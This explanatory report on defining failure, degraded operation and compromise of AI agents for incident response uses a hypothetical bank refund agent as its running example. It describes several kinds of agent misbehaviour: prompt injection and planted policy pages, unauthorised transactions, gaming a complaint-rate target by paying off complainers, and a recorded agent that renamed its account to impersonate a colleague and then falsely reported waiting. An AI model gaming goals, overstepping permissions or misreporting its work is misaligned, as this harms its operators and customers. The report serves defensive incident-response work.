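# Defining failure, compromise and degraded operation of AI systems for incident response

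## What a state definition must do for incident responders

Incident response is the organised work of detecting harmful events in computer systems, limiting the damage and restoring service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on it since 1991 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). The older routines work less well for AI systems. A language model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse or while it follows an outsider's instructions, so there may be no outage to alert responders. They then have to decide what condition the system is in. A failed system no longer delivers the service it exists for. A degraded system delivers less than it should but may still be worth using. In a compromised system, an attacker has gained unauthorised access to some part, altered it or begun to direct it,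 whether or not performance suffers. Each condition calls for a different action, up to shutting the system down.

Official guidance is still being developed. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a scope that includes attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order tells US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Both terms refer to the same systems, and "AI" remains the usual term.

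### The refund agent and its parts

In a hypothetical case, a bank's AI customer-service agent can read accounts and issue refunds. One Tuesday it answers every customer within seconds, as usual, but by ten o'clock it has paid out about twice the refunds of a normal Tuesday without triggering an alarm. The operations manager thinks the bank charged a fee by mistake overnight and customers want it back. An engineer blames the weekend's model update. The security analyst suspects that someone else may be using the agent's access to the payment system. All three explanations fit the figures, but they require different responses. The first means leaving the agent alone, the second rolling back the model, and the third cutting off the agent's access and saving the logs before anyone changes anything.

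Ordinary monitoring may not settle the argument. Tools that monitor networks, devices and logins can miss a change in a model's behaviour or a prompt injection (text planted in an agent's input that the agent treats as instructions), according to *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, ExecutiveGov's summary of the workshop's findings. Replaying the morning's conversations may not help much either, because a model can give different outputs under similar conditions.

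The phrase "the agent" also covers several separate parts. An AI system consists of the model and its prompts, data sources, memory, tools, credentials, serving software and monitors. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) divides the system into fourteen layers, but these eight parts are enough for the bank. Any one of them could produce Tuesday's figures by itself.

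| Part | In the refund agent | How it alone could raise the refund total |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that chooses each reply and action | An update makes it read pending charges as errors |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, including the refund rules | An edit drops the limit on repeat refunds |
| Data sources | Account records and policy pages it looks up | Someone plants a false policy page |
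| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | A false note says the bank owes a customer money |
| Tools | Functions that read accounts and issue refunds | The refund function pays twice after a time-out |
| Credentials | Keys that admit the agent to the payment system | A thief issues refunds with a copied key |
| Serving software | Programs that run the model and carry its requests | A faulty setting replays finished conversations |
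| Monitors | Logs, dashboards and alarms | The dashboard counts each refund twice, and nothing has risen |

Credentials are the part that responders most easily overlook. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, draws on the work of the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents. He reports that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never reach the inventories responders work from, so when an attacker takes one, nobody can say what it opens or which business function depends on it. Official guidance may have the same gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's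 executive complains that the guidance lists the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network as layers to monitor but leaves out identity. Vendors have an interest in pointing out gaps, but this one would matter to the bank, because a thief with a copied key never interacts with the model and there would be no sign of the theft in the model's logs.

### Where the response cycle needs a declaration

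*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of NIST Special Publication 800-61, the standard US guide to incident response. It organises the work around six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy, knowing what the organisation owns and what threatens it, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Organisations apply lessons to all six functions while the work is still under way. The 2012 edition presented incident response as a simple cycle, which suited a time when most incidents were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so a state declared in the first hour may have to stay valid through many shift changes.

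At five points in this cycle somebody has to commit to a judgement about the system:

1. In Detect, someone declares an incident because what they have seen meets the organisation's criteria.
2. At the start of Respond, a handler checks that an incident really has occurred and estimates how severe and urgent it is.
3. Later in Respond, someone decides that the criteria for starting recovery hold.
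4. In Recover, staff confirm that the restored system is operating normally.
5. Someone declares the recovery over, again against criteria.

The guide leaves the criteria to each organisation, but says responders should apply them to "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, which means that a declaration need not wait for proof. Guidance written for AI also asks organisations to set their own criteria. NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI includes establishing criteria for triaging and validating AI-related incidents, according to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and NIST, NSA and CISA ask for clear indicators, criteria and severity scores before an incident occurs. State definitions would give the bank these criteria.

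### Event, state, incident and harm

Much of the confusion in incident response comes from using one word for four things: events, states, incidents and harm. Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login or a single $40 refund. A state is the condition that someone declares the system to be in, and it lasts until someone lifts the declaration. An incident is an event, or a linked series of events, that the organisation has declared to need a response; US law defines cybersecurity incidents more narrowly. Harm is damage to somebody, such as money lost, a customer wrongly refused or private data disclosed to a stranger.

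The harm a system causes does not reliably indicate its state. Suppose a thief copied the agent's payment key on Monday night and has not used it. The system is compromised, but nobody has lost money. Now suppose the bank carelessly set no limit on repeat claims in its refund rules. The agent applies the rules exactly, word spreads, and by Tuesday the bank is losing thousands of dollars an hour, although the system works as specified and no attacker has touched it. A responder who inferred the system's state from the harm would miss the thief in the first case and look for an intruder in the second.

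NIST's early thinking is similar. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes two categories: attacks that compromise an AI system's security, and harm from an AI system's use or malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its revised guide the same way, because a technically secure system can still do damage through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. The split is useful for deciding who writes which guidance, but less useful during an incident, when responders may have to act before they know which category applies.

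### Two axes

Responders do better to assess the quality of the service separately from whether the bank can still trust that it controls the system. The service can be correct, degraded or failed, and control of the system can be trusted, suspected or compromised. Safety engineers would call a single wrong refund a failure, because they use the word for any incorrect service that results when a fault causes an error. Here, "failed" means the service is so far from correct that the bank cannot keep using it.

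| | Trusted | Suspected | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Refunds rise because the bank overcharged customers overnight | Every refund follows the rules, but someone has used the agent's key from an unfamiliar address | A thief holds a copy of the key and has not used it |
| **Degraded** | After an update the agent misreads one type of fee and refunds it wrongly | The wrong refunds cluster in a few newly opened accounts | A planted policy page makes the agent overpay one shop's customers |
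| **Failed** | The refund function pays every claim twice | The agent stops working minutes after an edit to its prompt that nobody admits to | Hidden instructions make the agent pay anyone who asks |

The quality axis determines how much of the service the bank can keep running, and the trust axis determines how it handles the system while it finds out more. If the agent is degraded but trusted, an engineer can simply roll back the update. If an attacker is involved, the same rollback may leave the stolen key working and wipe out the evidence, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI wants forensic copies taken before containment, the action that limits further harm. The top right-hand cell, a compromised agent that serves every customer correctly, has no place on a single scale from "fine" to "broken". Saul tells organisations to work out in advance where compromise can hide behind "normal"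 behaviour.

Any combination of positions on the two axes can occur, but the state on one axis can distort the reading on the other. Monitors are part of the system, and an attacker who can alter the logs can make a failed service look correct. Once the bank suspects the agent, it should therefore take the quality reading from a source outside the system, such as the payment ledger, rather than from the agent's own records.

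Control incidents are hard to place on the trust axis. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term for cases where an agent breaks its operator's limits in a significant way without direction from the operator or an attacker, for example by making unauthorised financial transactions. They exclude actions that follow from an adversarial prompt injection, because an attacker gave the instructions. The bank can hardly call an agent trusted after a control incident, but the agent is not compromised either, because there was no attacker. On Tuesday morning the bank cannot yet tell a control incident from a prompt injection, so "suspected" is the right declaration for both until someone has established whether there was an instruction and, if so, where it came from.

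### What makes a definition usable under pressure

"The agent is compromised when it behaves abnormally" sounds reasonable and is useless at ten o'clock. It does not say what counts as abnormal, over what period, or who decides. A working definition of "suspected" for the bank might run as follows, with invented figures:

> The state applies when the agent issues more than twice the refunds usual for that hour in any 30 minutes, and a check of 20 of them against the payment ledger finds at least one without a corresponding charge. The duty incident commander declares the state within ten minutes of the check. From then on, a person must approve every refund, while the agent keeps answering questions and staff copy the logs. The state ends when the commander declares a compromise, or when staff have explained every odd refund and matched every use of the payment key to a request from the agent.

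Choosing such figures well is a statistical problem of its own. What matters first is that the definition has five working parts.

**Observable evidence.** Two people looking at the same records should agree on the system's state. Those records have to exist, and Saul finds that many organisations lack logs of prompts and outputs, model version histories and traces of agents' decisions. An observable indicator can still be ambiguous. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a marked drift in a model's inputs or outputs may result from poisoning by an attacker or from a change in the world. The bank's definition therefore pairs the refund count with a check against the ledger.

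The definition needs a time window for counting, so that one busy minute does not trigger it, and a deadline for deciding, so that the three colleagues cannot argue indefinitely. Some decisions will have to be made before anyone can meet. Participants at NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. In those cases, the bank can let software impose the restriction immediately and have a person confirm or lift it afterwards. Nelson and colleagues likewise suggest automating some containment while still letting incident handlers choose actions manually.

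**A state definition must name the person who declares the state.** In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable both for declaring an incident and for taking the model offline, an AI engineer carries out both, and the legal team has a say before the model goes offline. The legal team's role is worth reconsidering, because lawyers are hard to reach at night. Whoever declares must also have the authority to accept the consequences. Nelson and colleagues note that leadership may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service. If so, the bank needs a deputy with that power on every shift.

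**Each state needs an action attached.** Without one, responders who declare a state still have to discuss what to do. Saul describes teams that improvise and end up doing more damage than the attacker, because they kill an agent and corrupt the systems downstream, or roll back a model and break the services that depend on it. He doesn't say how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations which fail to grasp the scope of an AI incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. The bank's definition therefore treats the agent as a set of parts, so that responders can restrict one tool and leave the rest of the service running. The action must also be broad enough, since an agent with several tools and connected services can keep operating elsewhere after the bank isolates one machine.

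**A state definition must include a condition for leaving the state.** That condition must rest on evidence about the cause and the safeguards. A return to normal refund levels would be a poor condition, because a thief may have paused for the day. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October 2026 guidance asks operators to verify that monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent. Without an agreed condition, the bank will probably either lift the restriction as soon as customers complain or keep a person approving every refund for months because nobody wants to authorize lifting it.

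## Failure as departure from correct service

Before the bank can declare that its agent has failed, it has to define correct service. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers have worked on that question since 1980, and studies of AI agents still use their vocabulary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a system's function as what people intend the system to do, and its specification as a description of that function. The service is the system's behaviour as experienced by its users, who can be people or other systems. Correct service implements the function, and a failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service.

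An outage can be defined as the whole period of incorrect service, even if the system keeps responding. By that definition, a bank's AI agent that promptly gives every customer a wrong answer is out of service, although its dashboard shows 100% availability. A deliberate halt by someone with authority is a shutdown, not an outage, so the agent has not failed merely because the bank switched it off.

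### From fault to failure

A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's internal state. An error that reaches the user becomes a failure. Suppose the bank has mistakenly charged a customer a $40 fee and she asks the agent to refund it.

1. A fault lies dormant. The bank's programmers wrote a check that blocks duplicate refunds by comparing each request with earlier ones. They assumed that a repeated request would look the same as the original, and for months nothing tests the assumption.
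2. Something activates the fault. The payment service pays the $40 but confirms it too late, and the agent's request times out.
3. An error appears. The agent's notes on the conversation now show that the refund did not go through. The notes are wrong, but the customer has exactly the money the bank owed her.
4. The error spreads. The model writes a new request, with "fee reversal" where the old one had "refund of fee". The check finds no match and lets it through.
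5. The service fails. The customer receives a second $40.

The weakness in the duplicate check is typical of AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional software can recognise a repeated request by a key, but a model generates the request from scratch each time, so a key derived from the original request may not match.

The payment service's late reply was a failure from the payment team's point of view and an external fault for the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) classifies any failure of a tool server that an agent relies on as an external fault. Two teams can therefore use different words for the same event and both be right, so they need to agree on where the system's boundary lies before they discuss what failed.

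Responders may never agree on the fault behind the double refund. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, and there are at least three candidates here: the slow payment service, the naive check and the decision to let the agent retry at all. The bank should declare a failure based on the service customers receive, because money would keep going out if it waited to find the fault first.

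An error doesn't always become a failure. A safeguard may catch it, or the system may overwrite the incorrect state before anything uses it. If the agent had checked the ledger before retrying, it would have found the payment. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs and found 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents resolved without help. In one case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed at the next step and went back to the airline's site. The agents resolved about 55% of errors in one set of tasks and a third in the other, with different models, so the bank could not assume that either rate applied to its own agent. Still, an alarm that stopped the agent at every error would often interrupt it when it would have recovered on its own.

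Errors can give useful warning, though. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to where each went wrong. The typical fault entered less than a fifth of the way through, and in 72% of the runs the record contradicted the error before the failure. In most of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. These findings rely on a language model's tracing. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often similar contradictions occur in runs that end well. The bank would need that number before setting an alarm for such contradictions.

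The chain gives the order of events but not where in the system they happen. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) criticises the classical scheme because it does not locate a failure within the stages of an agent's work. Responders also cannot easily work back from symptom to cause. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) says that the spread of faults through agentic systems is poorly understood, and uses 13,602 documented faults from 40 systems to look for statistical links between fault types, symptoms and root causes. The bank therefore has to use the chain together with its list of the agent's parts.

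### Sorting failures by what users see

Avižienis and colleagues sort failures from four viewpoints, none of which requires knowledge of the cause.

| Viewpoint | Kinds of failure | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Content | It refunds $400 for a $40 fee |
| | Timing | The right answer arrives ten minutes late |
| | Halt | It stops replying |
| | Erratic service | It sends fragments of answers at random moments |
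| Whether the system gives a warning | Signalled | It tells the customer that it cannot issue refunds now |
| | Unsignalled | It confirms a refund that never went out |
| Whether all users see the same thing | Consistent | Every customer hears the same wrong fee |
| | Inconsistent | Only holders of joint accounts get wrong answers |
| How much harm follows | Minor | The harm costs about as much as correct service is worth |
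| | Catastrophic | The harm costs orders of magnitude more, as when it sends account details to strangers |

Ordinary monitoring is good at finding halts and late replies. A content failure with no warning is more troublesome for an AI system, and the software around a model can turn a plain halt into one. Wang and colleagues scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one hand-built agent team. In 26 of the runs, a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A user would have seen that answer instead of an error message. Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-halt" if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by stopping. The bank should want its agent to be fail-halt, because a customer who gets no answer at least knows to ring a branch.

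The viewpoints also affect what responders do after the failure ends. If the agent halted, they can restore it and apologise. If it gave wrong answers without warning, they have to go back through the conversations, including those from before anyone noticed the outage, because customers may have acted on what they read. When a failure is inconsistent, one clean test does not show that complaints are mistaken, because a test account can keep getting correct answers all day while joint-account holders do not.

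### Where the definitions disagree

Under the main definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2017), the international vocabulary for systems and software engineering, a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it "within previously specified limits". The same entry also counts any externally visible deviation from the specification as a failure. Limits are useful for AI because they allow for some wrong answers, but somebody has to set them in advance.

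Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines failure in *Engineering a Safer World* as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function, as set by its behavioural requirements. By this definition, a component that meets its requirements has not failed, however bad the result.

| Case | Avižienis and colleagues | ISO/IEC/IEEE | Leveson |
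|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops answering | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| The agent misstates one fee, and its specification allows one wrong answer in 200 | A service failure, though the agent may still be dependable | No failure while the rate holds | No failure while the rate holds |
| The costly repeat claims, which the refund rules do not limit | Failure, because the specification misdescribed the function | No failure on the plain wording, but a fault in the specification | No failure, but an accident |

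The repeat claims should worry the bank most, because an engineer on night duty who read the ISO/IEC/IEEE wording literally would have no failure to declare while the bank lost money. Avižienis and colleagues avoid this problem by adding that a service also fails if it follows a specification that did not adequately describe the function. Laprie's school of engineers had worked on this clause for years.

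The terms "error" and "fault" can also mislead. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, "error" can mean a human mistake and "fault" its manifestation in the software, which reverses the order of the chain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) recommends those definitions for AI. The older engineering idea of failure does not fit software well. Electropedia's entry for *failure* (2020), from the international electrotechnical vocabulary, describes an item losing its ability to perform, and a note excludes items that consist only of software. A program with a bad refund rule has had that rule since its first day, so it has not lost an ability the way a worn bearing has.

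### When some wrong answers are expected

All these definitions assume that somebody can describe correct service. A bank can specify the correct output for every input to a program that calculates interest, but nobody can do this for every question a customer might ask a language model. *Miscomputation in software* (2017), a dialogue about programming errors, discusses the same problem using Google Translate as an example. One speaker proposes that its specification was to translate accurately, and another replies that this is closer to a marketing slogan.

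In conventional software, one output that contradicts the specification is a bug. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) contrasts this with machine learning, where developers expect occasional wrong predictions. It says that 30% accuracy may be good on a hard problem, while 99% may be merely acceptable on an easier one. Developers therefore judge machine-learning models by how often they are right.

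Suppose the bank's agent handles 5,000 conversations a day and gets 99.5% of them right. It would still give 25 wrong answers a day, or about two an hour over a twelve-hour day. If a single wrong answer put the agent in the failed state, the bank would have to withdraw it every morning.

Many of the model's mistakes need not count as failures. If the model proposes a wrong refund and the ledger check blocks it, the mistake is an error inside the agent, and the customer never sees it. If the wrong answer reaches the customer, Avižienis and colleagues would call it a service failure. They reserve "dependability failure" for when service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This is much closer to what responders mean when they say a whole system has failed.

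The bank can set a limit on how often the system is wrong, such as one wrong answer in 100 over a day. It also has to consider severity, because a refund of $40,000 instead of $40 counts as only one wrong answer. The bank should also check the rate for separate groups of customers, because an average can hide a group that the system serves badly. For example, the overall rate would be the same if all 25 wrong answers went to customers who write in Spanish.

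A single forbidden act is a failure, however well the agent performs otherwise. Wang and colleagues write an agent's specification in four parts: the goal, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and its budget. The bank will never describe the goal completely, but it can state that the agent must not show one customer's account to another or refund more than the original charge. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* likewise acknowledges that developers can formally state some invariants, such as fairness requirements, for a model without a conventional specification.

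*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that organisations can make it harder to assign blame for harm when they present misclassification and statistical error as inevitable. This is a reasonable objection to tolerating wrong answers. A tolerance agreed after an incident would be that kind of excuse, so the bank should set it in advance and name the person who accepted it.

A specification should still allow some failure. The contract for a new US air traffic control system at first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues use the original limit as an example of a fault in a specification, because an unjustifiably strict requirement can raise costs enough to make a project fail.

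### When the specification is wrong

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The service had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT kept answering throughout. After two days of monitoring, staff concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as they had intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) compared the longer account to a good post-mortem of an outage, though the fault was in a model's personality.

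OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No evaluation required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it on the strength of the other results. If the tests were the specification, the update met it. It is more sensible to apply the clause about misdescribed functions and call the update a failure, because the tests did not describe what ChatGPT was for.

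However, OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Measured against that document, the update failed in the ordinary sense, and no special clause is necessary. OpenAI had specified the behavior it wanted but tested for other things. This reading is more useful to responders because they can compare the written specification with the list of tests before the next incident and find which requirements are untested.

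The cause is less certain. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, may have combined to produce the behaviour. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In the fault-error-failure chain, the training choices were the faults, the altered model contained the error, and the failures began when users received its replies.

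A system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification doesn't adequately describe the system's function. Avižienis and colleagues accept that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and they call failures "subjective and disputable". Someone must therefore have the authority to declare a failure on judgement, even when the measurements look good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when user tests are favourable.

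An agent that games its stated goal is a harder case for the clause, because the measurements improve as the service gets worse. Suppose the bank tells its agent to keep complaints below 2% of conversations. The agent starts to refund anyone who threatens to complain, whether or not the bank owes them anything, and complaints fall to 0.5%. The agent has met its specification, but it has still failed if its function was to return money that the bank took by mistake. The operations manager may reply that the bank always intended the agent to buy off complaints at $40 each, and a responder cannot settle that argument during an incident.

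A list of permitted actions can settle sooner whether a system has failed. Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to get the location of some code from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It's hard to say whether the agent was gaming the instruction or had lost track of the task, but responders don't need to know that to declare a failure. The task did not authorise changes to the user directory, so the agent broke its specification when it renamed the account, long before the run ended with nothing done. The bank could likewise forbid refunds of any fee that its published schedule allows, and the first payment to a complainer without a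 valid claim would then be a breach.

Failure can also be defined too broadly. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) count Chinese censorship software among AI failures because many Western observers would consider its consequences harmful, though they acknowledge that it has exactly its intended effect. That may be a sound moral judgement, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether a system is working. The clause in Avižienis and colleagues is narrower, because it still measures the service against what people intended. Khlaaf classes harm that arises from the intention itself as a safety matter, and argues that AI developers have wrongly treated systems that meet their intent as safe.

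### Accidents in which no part fails

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson starts from the distinction between safety and reliability. Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce chemicals reliably while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable, but has made the plant safer if the procedure was dangerous that day.

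Leveson's clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during the descent, they generated spurious signals, as engineers expected of such legs. The software treated the signals as a sign of touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines, so the lander crashed. According to Leveson, neither the legs nor the software failed. The designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

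Avižienis and colleagues could answer that the software did fail, because its specification misdescribed its function, and everyone would agree that the spacecraft as a whole failed to land. So part of this dispute is about words and which level of the system one looks at. The practical difficulty remains, because an alarm that compared each part with its own requirements would not have gone off at any point during the descent.

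Leveson's example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* is less clear-cut. The ferry capsized at Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, and she describes those who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable as each deciding reliably on the information they had. But the crewman responsible for closing the bow doors was asleep, which most people would call a failure. Failed parts and interactions between sound parts can contribute to the same accident.

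The bank could have a failure like the lander's. Suppose the billing system automatically reverses any disputed fee overnight, while the agent refunds mistaken fees on request. A customer who disputes a fee and also asks the agent for a refund gets her money back twice, even though both systems followed their rules and every component's dashboard looks normal. The teams may be doing their jobs well too. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that employees can work very reliably towards goals other than safety and compromise safety in the process.

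A trigger that depends on failure would miss these losses. Responders who noticed them anyway would look for a broken part, perhaps roll back a working model, and find that the double payments continued. The trigger can also make a harmless problem seem serious. An agent that stops and passes its customers to human staff has failed, but restarting it in a hurry could be riskier than leaving it off for an hour. Leveson notes that there can be no failure if nobody has stated or even assumed any requirements, and a general-purpose chatbot is uncomfortably close to that situation.

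Khlaaf extends the criticism to methods that analyse a system part by part. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, whose components break at random and at measurable rates. Software failures, however, result from the design. The methods also do not account for problems that emerge only in the whole system.

*System safety* (2018) quotes Leveson's alternative, which is to move "from preventing failures to enforcing behavioral safety constraints". For the bank, one constraint might be that total refunds on a charge never exceed the charge, checked on the payment ledger. This would catch the duplicate request after the time-out, the repeat claims and the overlap with the billing system, even if nobody knew which part was responsible. ISO's guidance for carmakers, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), already covers both approaches. It treats malfunctions separately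 from "functional insufficiencies", in which the intended function is itself inadequate, and an annex gives a worked example based on Leveson's accident model.

Constraints reduce the problem of missing specifications, because a list of things that must never happen is much shorter than a description of every correct answer. But somebody still has to foresee each unacceptable outcome. For hazards that nobody listed, the bank needs a trigger based on the loss itself, such as refunds in one hour totaling $5,000 more than the fees it had charged by mistake. The duty commander could then open an incident and cap refunds even while every component still met its specification.

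## Degraded modes that are designed in advance

A degraded mode is reduced operation that the operator has designed, bounded and tested in advance. A duty commander can cap refunds and leave the agent running much more safely if someone has already worked out what the reduced service includes. Each degraded mode needs its own specification, which covers the functions the operator keeps and withholds, the acceptable error rate and waiting time, and how long the mode may last.

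Suppose that in one such mode the agent answers questions while staff issue refunds within four hours. If refunds take three hours, the mode is working, even though customers get less than usual. If they take two days, the mode has failed, and the bank has to stop the service or try something else. An agent that becomes slow or inaccurate after a bad update is also degraded on the quality axis, but it has no such limits because nobody designed that state.

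### Stopping, carrying on or doing less

When a fault occurs, a fail-safe system moves to a state where it can do little harm, usually by stopping its service. For example, a fail-safe railway signal turns red when it loses its control connection. A fail-operational system continues to provide full service after a fault, usually because a backup component takes over. Aircraft flight controls have to work this way because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A system that degrades gracefully drops its less important functions and keeps the rest.

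If the refund agent loses contact with the payment ledger, a fail-safe design issues no refunds. A fail-operational design switches to a second copy of the ledger. A design that degrades gracefully keeps explaining fees and passes refund requests to staff.

These labels apply only to particular faults in particular settings. A second ledger does not protect against a bad refund rule, and if it lags an hour behind the original, it may let duplicate refunds through. Stopping the agent may also be unsafe, for example if it is the only way to block a stolen card at night.

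### Counting a half-working system

The definition of a degraded mode also affects how reliable a system appears. Suppose the agent's model runs on two backend servers, either of which can answer customers. Each fails independently at a constant rate of 0.001 per hour, or once in 1,000 hours on average. One repairer restores them one at a time at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour, so a repair takes ten hours on average.

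Let p₂, p₁ and p₀ be the long-run shares of time with two, one and no backends working. While both work, either can fail, so the system leaves that state at 0.002 per hour. Over a long period it must move down from each state as often as it moves back up:

- 0.002 p₂ = 0.1 p₁, so p₁ = 0.02 p₂
- 0.001 p₁ = 0.1 p₀, so p₀ = 0.01 p₁ = 0.0002 p₂

The shares add up to 1, so p₂ = 1/1.0202.

| Backends working | Share of time | Hours a year |
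|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.02% | 8,586.6 |
| One | 1.96% | 171.7 |
| None | 0.02% | 1.7 |

The agent has about 1.7 hours of downtime a year if the bank counts the middle state as up, and about 173 hours if it counts that state as down. The machines and the repairer are the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the definition. Under the stricter count, buying a second backend would appear to double the downtime, because a single backend would be down for about 87 hours a year.

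If one backend can serve everybody within the normal limits, the bank should count the middle state as up. If it can handle questions but refunds have to wait, the bank should separately report 99.98% availability for questions and 98.02% for immediate refunds. It should decide how to count the middle state before anyone has seen the results, especially if a supplier's payment depends on them.

The 1.7 hours a year is an average, and customers would experience it as an outage of about ten hours roughly once every six years. The calculation also assumes that the two backends fail independently, which is doubtful when both run the same model with the same prompts. If a shared fault, such as a bad update, knocks out both backends once every 10,000 hours, the time with neither working rises to about 10.5 hours a year. The calculation also counts a backend that gives wrong answers as working.

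### Reduced modes for the refund agent

An AI system can lose part of its service in more ways than a pair of servers can. The bank could prepare at least four reduced modes.

| Mode | What it preserves | What it loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Ordinary conversation and immediate refunds | Accuracy on unusual cases | A planted policy page can mislead the smaller model too |
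| Read-only tools | Answers about accounts and fees | Refunds through the agent | The agent can show one customer's account to another |
| Human approval of each action | Refunds, with a person's judgement | Speed, and capacity at busy times | A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may approve its mistakes |
| Rules engine, a fixed program with no language model | Fast, repeatable decisions on simple cases, such as two identical charges | Free conversation and any case without a rule | A mistaken rule affects every customer it covers |

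The right mode depends on the fault. Switching to a smaller model helps when the main one is unavailable or has been damaged by an update, but it doesn't disable a stolen payment key. Read-only mode limits financial losses whatever is wrong with the model, if the bank enforces it outside the model by having the payment system refuse the agent's key. Telling the model in its prompt not to issue refunds isn't enough, because it would still be able to issue them.

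The bank also has to test each mode with the prompts and tools it will use. A smaller model that converses well may still call the refund function with the wrong amount.

Customers need to know when the agent is in a reduced mode, because otherwise they will rely on abilities it no longer has. For example, a customer who doesn't know that a person must approve her refund may ask again, leaving staff with two requests for one fee. Customers may also check important figures with a branch if they know that a simpler system is answering. The notice doesn't have to give the cause. If the bank suspects a thief, it can say that refunds will take until five o'clock without revealing that it is watching the payment key.

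The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires a driverless vehicle to signal a major failure immediately to its passengers, any remote operator and other road users. The regulation also covers what the vehicle should do next, which is the most developed example of a fallback state for an AI system.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 4 of its scale, the automated system must be able to reach this condition without human help. At level 3, it may depend on a person who is ready to take over. A vehicle has to meet several requirements before its operator can say that it has reached a minimal risk condition:

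1. It has a reason to end the trip, because something has failed or it has left the conditions it was designed for.
2. Its automated driving system still works well enough to carry out the fallback. If a total loss of power disables the system and a separate mechanism stops the vehicle, SAE International calls that a "failure mitigation strategy" instead.
3. It has come to a stable stop. A car that is creeping towards the kerb in "limp-home mode" has not got there yet.
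4. Stopping there reduces the risk of a crash, though nothing in the definition requires the lowest risk possible.

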